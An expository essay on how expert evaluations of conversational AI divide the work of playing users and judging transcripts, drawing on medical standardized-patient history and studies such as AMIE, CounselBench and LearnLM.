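# Dividing the work of playing users and judging transcripts in expert evaluations of AI behavior

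## The two jobs in a human test of an AI system

Some evaluations of AI systems use two groups of people. One group plays users and talks to the system. The other group, whose members hold professional credentials in the subject, later reads the transcripts and scores the system's behavior. An evaluation has a *divided design* when the people who talk to the AI system are not the people whose scores count as the expert verdict. Medical schools developed this method decades ago to assess students. An actor plays a patient, a student conducts the interview, and an examiner marks the student. Most of the same setup can be used with a chatbot in place of the student.

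Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* to test AMIE, a Google chatbot built for medical interviews, and printed one case in full in the supplement. A role-player posing as Patricia Wilson, aged 45, typed that she had felt central chest pain and discomfort in the upper stomach two hours earlier. AMIE asked what the pain felt like (a pressure, spreading down the left arm), then about her medical history, her family and her smoking. It urged her to seek an in-person evaluation at once and produced a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses, with unstable angina at the top. Three specialists in the relevant field, in this case cardiology, then scored the consultation without talking to the role-player. They had the transcript, AMIE's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an answer key that gave angina or a type of heart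 attack as the probable diagnosis.

Those scores depended on three jobs. Someone wrote the case of Patricia Wilson, who smokes ten cigarettes a day and whose father had a heart attack, someone played her, and someone judged the result. Two examination laboratories, in Canada and India, wrote cases for the study, and the researchers borrowed sample cases from the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. The other two jobs are the ones an evaluator can split, merge or hand to a machine. A *role-player* is a person paid to act as a user, following a written scenario. In medicine the role-player is a *simulated patient*, trained to portray the same patient consistently. A *judge* is a person with recognized credentials who scores a conversation without having taken part in it.

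In the AMIE study, the role-players filled in a questionnaire about how the consultation had gone, so people who play users in a divided design can still give their views, although the expert verdict comes from someone else. The study's "actors" were medical students, residents (doctors still in specialist training) and nurse practitioners, so the gap in credentials was narrower than the word suggests. There can also be no gap at all, as in the student examination described in *Improved clinical communication OSCE scores after simulation-based training*, where two faculty members staffed each station, one playing the patient and the other marking. Dividing the jobs is therefore a separate decision from assigning them to people with different credentials, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

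### Who talks and who scores

Researchers have filled the two jobs in several other ways. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for both. A *user simulator*, a language model instructed to play the user, played 366 invented patients, and *model judges*, language models that score transcripts against a list of criteria, scored 7,097 conversations with nine AI systems. The framework also lets human experts replace the model judges, with the simulated patients unchanged. Fajardo and colleagues describe an example of the opposite approach, earlier work by Johri and colleagues in which each dermatology resident did both jobs, holding consultations with the models and then rating them.

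A test can also use real users instead of people playing them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and three independent clinicians later rated the conversations.

| Arrangement | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
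| Role-player plus expert judge | Conversations on cases with a known answer, and expert scores from people who saw only the record | Tu and colleagues |
| One person in both jobs | A score from an expert who steered the conversation and was on the receiving end of it | The dermatology residents in Johri and colleagues |
| User simulator plus expert judge | As many conversations as anyone wants, with expert scores on as many as the experts have time to read | An option in the framework of Fajardo and colleagues |
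| User simulator plus model judge | Scores on thousands of conversations, easy to rerun after every change to the system | Fajardo and colleagues |
| Real users plus expert judge | Conversations about real complaints, scored by experts, with the right answer arriving later or never | Brodeur and colleagues |

In the last row, unlike the others, nobody writes the scenario, so there is no answer key. Brodeur and colleagues had to wait eight weeks and then take the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. They also needed a physician to watch every chat live, ready to stop it, which is unnecessary when an actor plays the patient. For safety, they excluded patients with known pregnancies and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. A role-player can present a dangerous case on demand, but a study of real patients can only test the problems they happen to have.

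### From the programmed patient to the OSCE

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first simulated patient at the University of Southern California in 1963. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, the idea came partly from a patient at a neurology board examination who "fixed" a hostile, rough-handed examinee by moving an abnormal reflex from one side of the body to the other. If a patient could fake a neurological sign, a healthy person could presumably learn to do it for teaching. Barrows coached a woman named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic with multiple sclerosis, and modeled the character on a real patient, including her anxiety. McWilliams both played the patient and recorded what each student had done, using a checklist Barrows wrote.

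Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson, an education researcher at the same university, published the technique in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Medical schools around the country complained to the dean. Barrows had set a high bar for the acting, which the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014) quotes: coaching so accurate "that the simulation cannot be detected by a skilled clinician". The term "standardized patient" came later, out of testing, where it matters that every examinee meets the same patient. ("Patient actor" is common in AI papers, but a committee of German medical educators avoids it as too trivializing, as *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* explains.)

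In 1975, Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland introduced the exam that made simulated patients routine. They wanted to fix the traditional bedside test, in which two examiners watched a student deal with a few patients, and much depended on which patients and examiners the student happened to get. Harden's students instead rotated through five-minute stations, and at some of them an examiner filled in a checklist agreed in advance. This became the *OSCE*, or objective structured clinical examination, a medical exam made of timed stations with simulated patients and a marking scheme. Harden left open whether an examiner should watch and do the marking, or whether the simulated patient should be a doctor, unknown to the students, who acted and scored at the same time.

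Licensing bodies later made opposite choices about who should do the scoring (Boulet, Smee and colleagues, 2009, *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions*). In the Canadian examination, which began in 1992, physicians sat in the room and scored the encounters. In the main US examination, which began in 2004, the simulated patients did the scoring with checklists and rating scales, and physicians marked only the notes that candidates wrote afterwards. The US examination had covered more than 1.4 million encounters by the time Boulet and colleagues wrote.

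A third examination, for osteopathic physicians in the US, mixed the two. Simulated patients scored communication and history-taking, while physicians around the country watched recordings online and rated the osteopathic treatment. Of the three, this examination most resembles a modern AI evaluation, because its physician judges could not ask questions and worked remotely from recordings, while the Canadian examiners were in the room with the candidate.

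### What the judges work with

A *scenario pack* is a written brief that tells a role-player who the user is, what is wrong, what to say at once and what to reveal only if asked. It can be very short. One of Harden's described a 23-year-old nurse with asthma since childhood who smoked ten to fifteen cigarettes a day and had come into hospital with sudden breathlessness, and listed a few symptoms she did not have. The packs in the AMIE study also included a correct diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives, and the judges saw the full packs. This makes it easier for them to spot a missed diagnosis, but it may also make a missed question look more obvious than it was at the time.

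The *rubric* is the list of questions and scales that a judge uses to score a conversation. Some items are nearly factual. Simulated patients at Tufts University answer questions such as whether the student checked their glands or asked about family medical history, according to Tufts Now's *By Playing a Role, Standardized Patients Help Future Doctors Improve Their Skills* (2024). Other items ask for an opinion on a scale, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the doctor looked after the patient's welfare. A careful layperson can probably tell whether a student checked the glands, but may not be able to judge whether a treatment plan is appropriate. Most of the case for credentialed judges rests on items like the second.

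Judges can interpret the same scale differently, so evaluators use *calibration*, which is practice rating and discussion to help judges interpret the rubric the same way. The AMIE team wrote instructions with worked examples and revised them until clinicians in the US, India and the UK rated similarly.

*Blinding* means withholding from participants a fact that could bias the score, here whether the replies came from a human or a machine. Tu and colleagues tested AMIE against primary care physicians through the same text chat, did not tell the role-players which they were talking to, and instructed both sides to conceal whether they were human. The judges received the two consultations unlabeled and in random order. But removing labels does not guarantee blinding. According to the supplement, AMIE's style differed notably from the physicians', and a judge who has read a few long, well-organized,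 consistently sympathetic replies can guess which consultation was AMIE's. Someone doing both jobs can make the same guess while still deciding what to ask next.

The same study was a *crossover comparison*. Each simulated patient had one consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order, so that neither side got easier cases or always got the role-player's second, better-rehearsed performance. This keeps the scenario constant, but the patient may still reveal different facts in each conversation, as happened in the Patricia Wilson case. When the physician asked what medical conditions she had, the role-player gave her age and mentioned a vitamin preparation. When AMIE asked about her medical history, she volunteered a diagnosis of gallstones from five years before, which matters because biliary disease was one of the alternative diagnoses in the key. Only the physician heard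 about her brother's high cholesterol. Some of these differences follow from how each question was worded, and some look like luck.

### Severity and consistency

Judges can go wrong in two quite different ways, and it helps to write them down. Suppose the score a judge gives is

*q* − *s* + *e*

where *q* is the real quality of the conversation, *s* is the judge's *severity*, and *e* is an error that changes unpredictably from one conversation to the next. A harsh judge has a high *s* and a lenient one a negative *s*. A judge has good *consistency* when *e* stays small. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, likewise list systematic leniency and inconsistent grading as separate faults in examiners.

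If one judge scores three conversations 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 4, 3 and 2, they disagree on every score but rank the conversations identically. This difference in severity is harmless when the question is which system is better and the same judge scores both in a crossover, because the judge's severity, *s*, appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It cancels only if the judge is equally severe towards both systems, which is another reason for blinding, and only if the scale has room to show a difference, which it doesn't when a judge is so lenient that everything gets a 5. Severity matters a great deal when the question is whether a system is safe enough to release, because the verdict shifts with it.

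Subtraction doesn't remove inconsistency, but adding judges reduces it. If three judges make independent errors of similar size, averaging their scores shrinks the typical error by about 42 percent. Averaging does not reduce errors that all three share, such as a preference for long answers. The usual check, *inter-rater reliability*, measures how far independent judges give the same conversation the same score, usually after correction for chance, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the judges make.

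A small study from the University of Calgary shows why the distinction matters for choosing judges. In *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?*, McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues (2006) compared simulated patients' and physicians' marks for 52 medical students. Simulated patients gave an average of 90.4 percent and physicians 82.2 percent. The physicians' marks predicted how students did on a later written exam, but the simulated patients' marks did not. If the simulated patients had simply been more generous to every student by the same amount, their marks would still have predicted the exam results. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore suspect that they marked inconsistently, perhaps because they could not tell surface knowledge from deep understanding.

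The inference is reasonable but shaky. The two groups marked different stations, and the physicians marked six while the simulated patients marked only two. An average over two stations is noisier than one over six, so the simulated patients' marks would probably have predicted less well even if the patients had judged as skillfully as the physicians.

### Three positions

Those who favor dividing the jobs hold that playing the user and judging the transcript take different skills. They add that judges outside the conversation can be kept from knowing its source, and that several of them can score the same conversation. Those who would give both jobs to one expert answer that a good judge needs to ask the next question, and that someone who has played the user knows things about the conversation that a reader has to guess. Others would give one or both jobs to language models, first of all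 because tests with people are hard to scale. Fajardo and colleagues argue that human role-players and evaluators are so expensive to organize that such tests become occasional audits, which are of little use to a developer who changes the system every week.

These positions differ on five questions. The first is whether people playing a part behave like users who really have the problem. The second is whether judges with better credentials reach different verdicts or the same ones at a higher price. The third is whether expert judges agree with one another enough for their scores to be meaningful. The fourth is what a judge misses by reading a conversation instead of taking part in it. The fifth is how much each arrangement costs for the number of conversations it can cover.

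## The case for dividing the jobs

The first argument for dividing the jobs is that it saves the time of specialists, who are usually the scarcest people in an expert evaluation. Playing a patient in a text chat can take twenty minutes, most of it spent answering questions from a brief, and a trained actor or a medical student can do that. The argument assumes that deciding whether a treatment plan suits a patient with unstable angina takes a cardiologist. In the AMIE study, three specialists scored each of 318 conversations, producing 954 sets of scores. If every specialist had needed to play the patient first, the study would have required 954 conversations instead of 318, and specialists would have spent up to 318 hours playing patients in addition to their scoring time.

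Sharing one conversation among several experts also makes their scores easier to interpret. Suppose three experts each chat with a system and give it 5, 4 and 2. The scores alone don't show whether the experts judge differently or the system did worse in the third chat. When three experts read the same transcript, they are scoring the same *q*, so any disagreement comes from differences in their severity or from their errors. An evaluator can then take the middle score, which limits the effect of one eccentric judge.

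Judges who read transcripts don't have to be online when the conversation happens. The AMIE team staffed the live chats with whichever physicians were free, but it could choose judges by subject and region, so Canadian lung specialists scored the respiratory cases written in Canada. Judges are also easier to blind when they read transcripts, because someone in a live chat notices how quickly the replies arrive, and a transcript can omit the timing.

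Another argument for dividing the jobs is that it makes comparisons between systems fairer. A crossover, in which one person plays the same case with two systems, is possible whether or not that person also judges. But an expert who does both jobs may form an opinion during the first conversation, look for the same fault in the second, and then score what they find. A separate judge can at least see any leading questions in the transcript.

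More broadly, the role-player has a stake in the conversation. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes playing a patient may be pleased or irritated by the experience, and may blame the system for confusion that their own vague answer caused. A judge outside the conversation can see both sides of the misunderstanding. Tu and colleagues wanted the view of a "non-participating professional observer" alongside the role-player's.

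### How the AMIE study worked

The 159 cases came from India (75), Canada (70) and the UK (14). Most concerned the heart, lungs, digestive system or nervous system, and fewer came from internal medicine, urology, obstetrics and gynecology. The team left out psychiatry and children's medicine. India and Canada each had ten actors and ten primary care physicians, and the two groups of actors shared the UK cases. The physicians had a median of seven years' experience after residency, and each had two practice sessions with the chat window before the study began.

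The actors played each case once with AMIE and once with a physician, and ended each conversation within twenty minutes. AMIE or the physician then filled in a form, listing three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The form also covered recommended tests, treatment and follow-up, and whether the patient should have an in-person visit. The specialists also scored these answers, which the actor playing the patient had not necessarily seen.

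Tu and colleagues built 58 rating axes from a questionnaire that British patients complete about their doctors, the marking scheme of a Royal Colleges of Physicians examination, and a review of good practice in patient-centered communication. They also added items on diagnosis and treatment. They then split the axes according to who was in a position to answer. Actors scored 26, including whether the doctor was polite and made them feel at ease. Specialists scored 32, including how well the doctor took a history and whether the proposed investigations were appropriate. Both groups rated how the doctor handled the patient's concerns. The specialists gave a single score from 1 to 5 for building a relationship, while the actors answered a checklist of questions, such as whether the doctor had shown interest in them as a person.

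The judges were 33 specialists: 18 from India, 12 from North America and three from the UK. For each case, the same three specialists scored both conversations. They also marked confabulations, meaning statements that were false or referred to information nobody had given. The team used the median score for questions on a scale, so scores of 5, 4 and 2 counted as a 4. A majority vote decided whether a diagnosis matched the answer key.

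The team compared the ratings case by case with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between AMIE's score and the physician's in each case, drops ties, and ranks the remaining differences by size. It then adds up the ranks for the cases where AMIE scored higher and, separately, for those where the physician did. If neither side were better, the two sums should be about equal. With 58 axes and no real differences, about three would still look significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the team also corrected for the number of tests.

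### What the judges and actors found

The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of their 26 axes. The exception was whether the doctor acknowledged mistakes, a question that applied in only 46 cases. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of their 32 axes, and found no significant difference in how appropriately each side recommended urgent or in-person care or in how often each side confabulated.

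AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'. The correct diagnosis was more often among its top guesses, whether one guess was counted or as many as ten. The physicians listed only about five diagnoses on average, so AMIE had more chances to be right when more guesses counted. But it also led when only the first diagnosis counted, where list length makes no difference.

Because the team had kept the conversations, it could investigate where this lead came from by having AMIE diagnose from the physicians' transcripts. In this comparison, which a language model scored, AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had asked the questions itself, and more accurate than the physicians' own. The physicians had asked good enough questions but interpreted the answers less well than AMIE did. The team couldn't have learned this from only a score for each conversation.

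AMIE's 55 wins on 58 axes are far from independent, because the same people scored the same conversations on many axes. A reader who is impressed by one long, orderly reply may mark up politeness, clarity and empathy together. AMIE wrote considerably more than the physicians, although its chats had about as many turns and the actors wrote about as much in them. Tu and colleagues accept that the length and structure of its replies may explain some of the empathy ratings, because they could suggest that more time had gone into each answer. The same differences in style weakened the blinding. One way to measure how much is to ask each judge, after scoring, which doctor was the machine and count the correct answers.

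The physicians were also less prepared for the format than AMIE. Doctors are more used to consulting by telephone or video than by live text chat, and the physicians had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE's training had optimized it for this kind of dialogue. Only 20 physicians took part, each holding about eight consultations, but the statistical tests treat the 159 cases as independent. If a few physicians typed slowly or disliked the format, they would have lowered the scores in many cases. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these 20 physicians in this chat interface than about physicians in general.

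The mix of cases may also have affected the results. Only ten cases described patients with no new condition to worry about, and AMIE's lead on those was not statistically significant. Much of primary care is ruling out disease, so a system that tends to find something wrong could do better on this set than in a clinic.

Most of these problems have little to do with dividing the jobs. If specialists had played the patients themselves, the physicians would still have been typing in an unfamiliar format, and the blinding would probably have been worse. Dividing the jobs doesn't guard against the sponsor's interests either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors. Outside judges can keep a role-player's irritation out of the scores, but someone still has to choose the cases, the rubric and the judges.

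There is some evidence that the role-players were consistent. Actors in both countries played 40 of the cases, and neither AMIE nor the physicians did significantly better in one country than in the other. A comparison of only 40 cases would miss a modest difference, but the result is what we would expect if the script mattered more than the actor.

### Pictures, oversight and video

Google's researchers have since used the design for more demanding consultations. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, let the patients send images. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, put a supervising physician between the conversation and the judges. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, moved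 from typing to live video in August 2026. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, describe a version for patients who return for several visits. They compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 cases, and both actors and specialists again gave scores.

| Study | Who played the patient | Who played the doctor | Who judged | What the judges had |
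|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 20 actors; 159 cases, each played twice | AMIE; 20 primary care physicians | 33 specialists, three per case | Transcript, written diagnoses and plan, full scenario pack |
| Saab and colleagues | 20 actors (25 according to the abstract); 105 cases, each played twice | AMIE; 19 primary care physicians | 18 specialists, three per conversation | Transcript, written diagnoses and plan, answer key |
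| Vedadi and colleagues | Actors from the US and Canada; 60 cases, each played three times | AMIE; 20 primary care physicians; 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 19 primary care physicians | Transcript, clinical notes before and after a supervisor's edits, message to the patient, answer key |
| Nagda and colleagues | 15 actors; 100 cases, each played three times | AMIE by video; AMIE by text; 10 primary care physicians by video | 20 primary care physicians, the same one for all three versions of a case | Recording, transcript, written diagnoses and plan, a 20-point rubric for each case |

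In the image study, the actors could upload a skin photograph, a heart tracing or a document such as a lab report when the doctor asked for one. The team chose ambiguous images and wrote the histories around them, so that neither the image nor the history alone was enough for a confident diagnosis. Half of the tracings and documents were smartphone photos of a computer screen, to imitate what patients send. The specialists preferred AMIE on seven of the nine new axes about handling images, and on 29 of the 32 others.

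This study supports using expert judges, because a layperson can hardly tell whether someone has read a heart tracing correctly. The specialists' ratings also helped explain the results. When they rated an image as poor, both sides diagnosed less accurately, but AMIE lost less accuracy than the physicians did. AMIE had a clear overall lead in diagnosis, but when Saab and colleagues analyzed each type of image separately, the lead was significant only for documents. Here a language model compared the diagnoses with the answer key, whereas specialists did this in the original study. Part of AMIE's advantage in communication may come from describing what it saw. In one example, AMIE summarized the patient's photographs of an arm, while the physician used them to reach a diagnosis but didn't directly discuss them with the patient.

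### Experts judging experts

The oversight study tested g-AMIE, a restricted version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual advice. It writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A supervising physician then edits both and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly. The human doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same rules. The supervisors did not know who had conducted the interview.

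g-AMIE and the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided giving advice in 90 and 92 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the physicians. A single evaluator made each of those calls, and when the team had earlier asked three people to label individual replies for medical advice, they agreed only 80 percent of the time. The judges also rated the combined work of interviewer and supervisor. They approved of its overall quality in 68 percent of cases with g-AMIE, 43 percent with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35 percent with the physicians. None of the human groups had trained for this odd way of working, so Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a measure of how good they are in practice.

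The supervisors thought that about 40 percent of the sections they reviewed needed changes that mattered clinically, but the independent judges saw no reliable improvement from the edits. They rated the edits to g-AMIE's work as making the diagnoses better in about 7 percent of cases and worse in about 22 percent. If the supervisors had graded their own edits, the study would probably have reported that supervision helped.

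That is a strong argument for keeping the judge separate from the person whose work is being tested, but it doesn't prove that the judges were right. Both groups were primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, so credentials probably don't explain the difference between them. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have imagined different settings for the notes. Some supervisors edited for billing or for the next doctor who would read the note, and a judge who pictured another purpose could easily see such an edit as pointless.

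### Live video

For the video study, the team wrote cases that gave the doctor something to see or hear. One actor played Maria Lopez, a 38-year-old with a dull ache in her upper stomach. She had been taking ibuprofen almost daily for knee pain but would mention it only if asked. Actors could also perform movements on request, such as raising an arm or pressing on the abdomen. The team left out skin conditions, which actors can't fake convincingly.

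Nagda and colleagues used primary care physicians as judges instead of specialists because they considered them more appropriate peers for this kind of consultation. A single judge scored all three versions of a case, so the judge's severity still cancels when the versions are compared, but there is no longer a panel to average out one person's errors. To catch differences that broad scales might miss, the team gave each case its own 20-point checklist, and the judge could give full, half or no credit for each point.

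AMIE scored 83 percent on these checklists and the physicians 68 percent. Its first diagnosis was correct in 91 percent of cases, against 77 percent for the physicians, though the difference was no longer significant when any of the top three diagnoses counted. The gap was widest in observation and physical examination, where AMIE scored 74 percent and the physicians 47 percent. The physicians often asked questions instead of having patients perform movements, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. It isn't clear how many of these examinations were worth the patient's time.

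Recordings gave the judges evidence that a transcript would have left out. One judge noticed that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right and that AMIE had failed to correct the mistake. AMIE scored higher on the checklists by video than by text, 83 to 75 percent, mostly because of the examination items, but its diagnoses were about equally good in both formats.

In a pilot with 20 cases, AMIE and physicians consulted by text, voice and video, and a language model scored the results. Going from text to voice raised the physicians' score from 56 to 67 percent, but AMIE's only from 72 to 74. With video, the physicians reached 69 percent and AMIE 80. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but typing seems to account for some but not all of AMIE's lead over physicians in the earlier text-based work.

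Voice also made blinding harder. AMIE's synthetic speech was recognizable, and it had no face on the screen, so the team asked the physicians to keep their cameras off. This removed one clue and was meant to keep the comparison fair to AMIE, but it may have made it less fair to the physicians, because a doctor's face helps to build trust on a real video call.

Even so, the actors no longer preferred AMIE on every measure. They rated it higher for assessing and explaining their condition, but they leaned towards the physicians, though not significantly, for building rapport and partnership, and saw no clear difference in empathy. The judges, working from the recordings, instead gave AMIE significantly higher marks for both empathy (82 to 71 percent) and fostering a relationship with the patient (80 to 69 percent).

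## The case for letting one person do both jobs

The simplest argument for letting the person who played the user also score the conversation is that the AI was talking to that person. If the actors in the video study didn't find AMIE more empathetic than the physicians, it isn't obvious that a judge watching a recording should overrule them.

Someone who plays the user and then judges the transcript knows things that the transcript doesn't show. Suppose the actor playing Maria Lopez mentions that her knee has been bad, as a hint that she takes something for it, and the doctor sympathizes and moves on. The actor knows that the doctor missed the hint, but a separate judge may read the remark as small talk. *LearnLM* (2024), a Google study of AI tutors, had educators play the learners and other educators read the transcripts. The team chose to analyze the role-players' written comments because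 they gave insight into the "firsthand experience" of learning with each tutor.

An expert who plays the user can also test a suspicion during the conversation. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for back pain without asking about pregnancy. A pharmacist playing the user can reply that she is seven months pregnant and see whether the chatbot withdraws the advice. A lay role-player would probably thank the chatbot and move on, and even an expert judge could then only note that it never asked.

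There is a statistical argument too. The AMIE study collected three sets of specialist scores on each of AMIE's 159 conversations, or 477 in all. If each specialist had also played the patient, the same 477 scores would have come from 477 conversations. Let *V* be the variance in real quality between conversations (the average squared distance from the mean), and *W* the variance that judges add through severity and error. The variance of AMIE's average score is then

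*V*/159 + *W*/477 with three judges per conversation, and

*V*/477 + *W*/477 with one.

The second figure is smaller whenever conversations differ in quality, so for a fixed number of scores, it is better to score new conversations than to have more judges score the same ones. This comparison assumes that the extra conversations use new cases and that judges' errors are independent, and it leaves out the time needed to hold three times as many conversations.

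### The patients who marked Step 2 CS

Simulated patients did much of the scoring in Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), a US medical licensing exam. According to *The Introduction of Clinical Skills Assessment* (Hawkins, Swanson and colleagues, 2005), candidates typically saw 12 simulated patients and wrote a note after each encounter, and they had to pass three components on the same attempt. The first-attempt pass rates below come from *The United States Medical Licensing Exam Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination*.

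| Component | Who scored it | Pass rate, US and Canadian schools | Pass rate, other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated clinical encounter | Patients, with a checklist of questions and examination steps; physicians, for the written note | 96% | 81% |
| Communication and interpersonal skills | Patients, on rating scales | 98% | 94% |
| Spoken English | Patients, on rating scales | Over 99% | 93% |

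Hawkins and colleagues considered yes-or-no checklists a reliable and efficient way for patients to record what a candidate had asked and examined. They chose physicians to score the notes partly because involving medical experts would add credibility. The communication scales were meant to capture the patient's point of view, so the patient was the "expert rater".

The patients needed a good deal of supervision. They had to act consistently and score accurately in stations that didn't count before they could score real candidates, and staff later reviewed random performances, live or on video. Patients from several test centers also scored recordings so the organizers could adjust for harsher scoring at some centers. From June 2012, the communication scale focused on five functions, including gathering information and supporting emotions, according to ECFMG (2011), the body that certifies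 foreign medical graduates and helped run the exam.

The exam ended for reasons that had little to do with who did the scoring. The pandemic stopped it in March 2020, and the sponsors planned to bring back a better version online but gave up in January 2021. In a podcast from USMLE (2021), the licensing program, officials mentioned unreliable connections, the difficulty of supervising candidates remotely and unequal access, as well as older complaints about fees and travel to one of only six cities. They said that "no one single factor" had decided it. AAMC's *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam* adds that an online version would have lost the physical examination without saving much money.

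US students paid $1,300 to take a test that about 95 percent of them passed on the first try. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) cites an estimate that it cost over $1.1 million to find each US student who failed more than once.

Tsichlis and colleagues describe two studies that are more relevant here because they compared the scores with later assessments of the same doctors as residents. Scores for communication and for interpreting data correlated modestly with the later assessments, but scores for gathering data did not. Patients supplied the data-gathering scores by ticking off what the candidate did, so they did worse on their most factual task than on communication, where they counted as experts. Physicians did not have a strong record as examiners either. An earlier licensing exam had them question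 candidates at the bedside, but its organizers dropped this method in 1964 after studies found that results depended more on the examiner than on the candidate.

### Clinicians who write the hard questions

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians first to judge answers and then to write difficult questions. The team recruited 100 mental health professionals through the freelance platform Upwork and checked their credentials. For each of 100 questions from a public counseling forum, the team collected answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the forum's top-voted answer from a human therapist. Each professional rated all four answers to five questions without knowing who wrote them or that some came from AI. Each answer had five raters, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. The median rater spent 82 minutes on the task.

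The raters gave Llama an average of 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.28 for GPT-4, 3.26 for Gemini and 2.60 for the therapists. They agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five scales. They also explained their ratings and marked the passages they objected to, which the team used to identify six specific kinds of failure, such as recommending a medication or speculating about symptoms.

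Ten of the raters then wrote questions that might provoke those failures, two each per failure. The team put all 120 questions to nine models. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85 percent of its answers to the questions designed to elicit them, and named specific medications in 47 percent of its answers to the medication questions. No other model exceeded 10 percent on medications. GPT-4 speculated about symptoms in 45 percent of the relevant answers, although raters had flagged only 7 percent of its answers to the ordinary forum questions for medical advice of any kind. These two figures come from different raters and labels, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the questions worked as intended.

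This supports letting experts choose what to ask. It is weaker evidence for letting them score the result, because Li and colleagues gave that job to five other practitioners. They also didn't ask laypeople to write questions for comparison, and a careful layperson given the same definitions and real examples of each failure as the clinicians might have written some of the same questions. Each model gave only one answer, so the format also left out the main advantage of being in the conversation, which is the chance to follow up.

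*LearnLM* comes closer to fully combining the two designs. Its role-players (the paper gives both 168 and 186) all had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Each played a learner in conversations of at least ten turns with two unlabeled AI tutors, in random order, then rated and compared the tutors. More than 220 other educators separately assessed the transcripts, usually with three educators for each pair of conversations. An evaluator with the budget for this can use both designs.

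### Ten students at five levels of expertise

A role-player who also rates does not have to be an expert. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested PASSING, a system that asks users a question or two to find out how much they know about a topic, then adjusts its answer to suit them. Ten graduate students in computer science and AI played the users. Each held 50 conversations, ten at each of five levels from novice to expert. They had sample replies, a list of the concepts a person at each level would know, and a guide to how such a person reasons.

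Because Cao and Huang assigned the levels, they could check the system's guesses. PASSING identified the right level in 56 to 77 percent of conversations, depending on the underlying model and the set of questions. An older method that relies on a user's past conversations was right in 16 to 20 percent, no better than picking one of five levels at random. After each conversation, the students also rated how factually accurate and comprehensible the answer was and how satisfied they were with it. Satisfaction averaged 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 for PASSING and 3.3 to 3.6 for the older method.

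Role-players have special knowledge of their own experience, but not of the experience of the person they are pretending to be. The students knew whether the system's questions had annoyed them. For factual accuracy, they compared the answer with a reference answer, which anyone with the transcript could do. But to rate comprehensibility, a graduate student playing a novice had to guess what a real novice would understand, and some of the questions came from school science tests. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), an earlier Google report on AI tutors, similarly notes that experts who play learners are not actually learning.

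The satisfaction scores also come from only ten people, however many conversations they held. Because PASSING asks questions before answering and the older method doesn't, the students could easily tell the two apart.

### Objections and replies

A role-player's score is one person's view of one conversation, so a low score may only reflect a harsh rater. Step 2 CS addressed this by having each candidate meet a dozen patients. If their errors were independent, averaging 12 ratings would shrink the typical error by about 71 percent. An AI system can likewise be rated by as many people as are available to talk to it. This gives a sound average for the system but doesn't show whether a particular reply was dangerous. Several people have to look at the same reply to judge that.

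Role-players also can't forget their own tactics. A clinician who planted a clue may mark a system down for missing it, even if few people would have noticed it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the suicide risk of users played by a language model, and the researchers left out the ratings of one clinician who had helped write the user profiles. That was sensible, because the question was whether a reader could recognize the risk. But knowing what the user was trying to say helps a rater judge whether the user felt heard. And role-players can still be kept from knowing which system they are talking to, as they were in *LearnLM*.

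A friendly chat may also make the role-player a generous judge, but the evidence is mixed. In the Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues found that real patients tended to rate AMIE's conversations somewhat less favorably than the clinicians who read them did. Readers can be too generous as well. The professionals in *CounselBench* gave Llama the best overall score even though they flagged its answers for medical advice twice as often as GPT-4's. Asking raters separately about specific faults probably helps more than using raters who weren't in the conversation.

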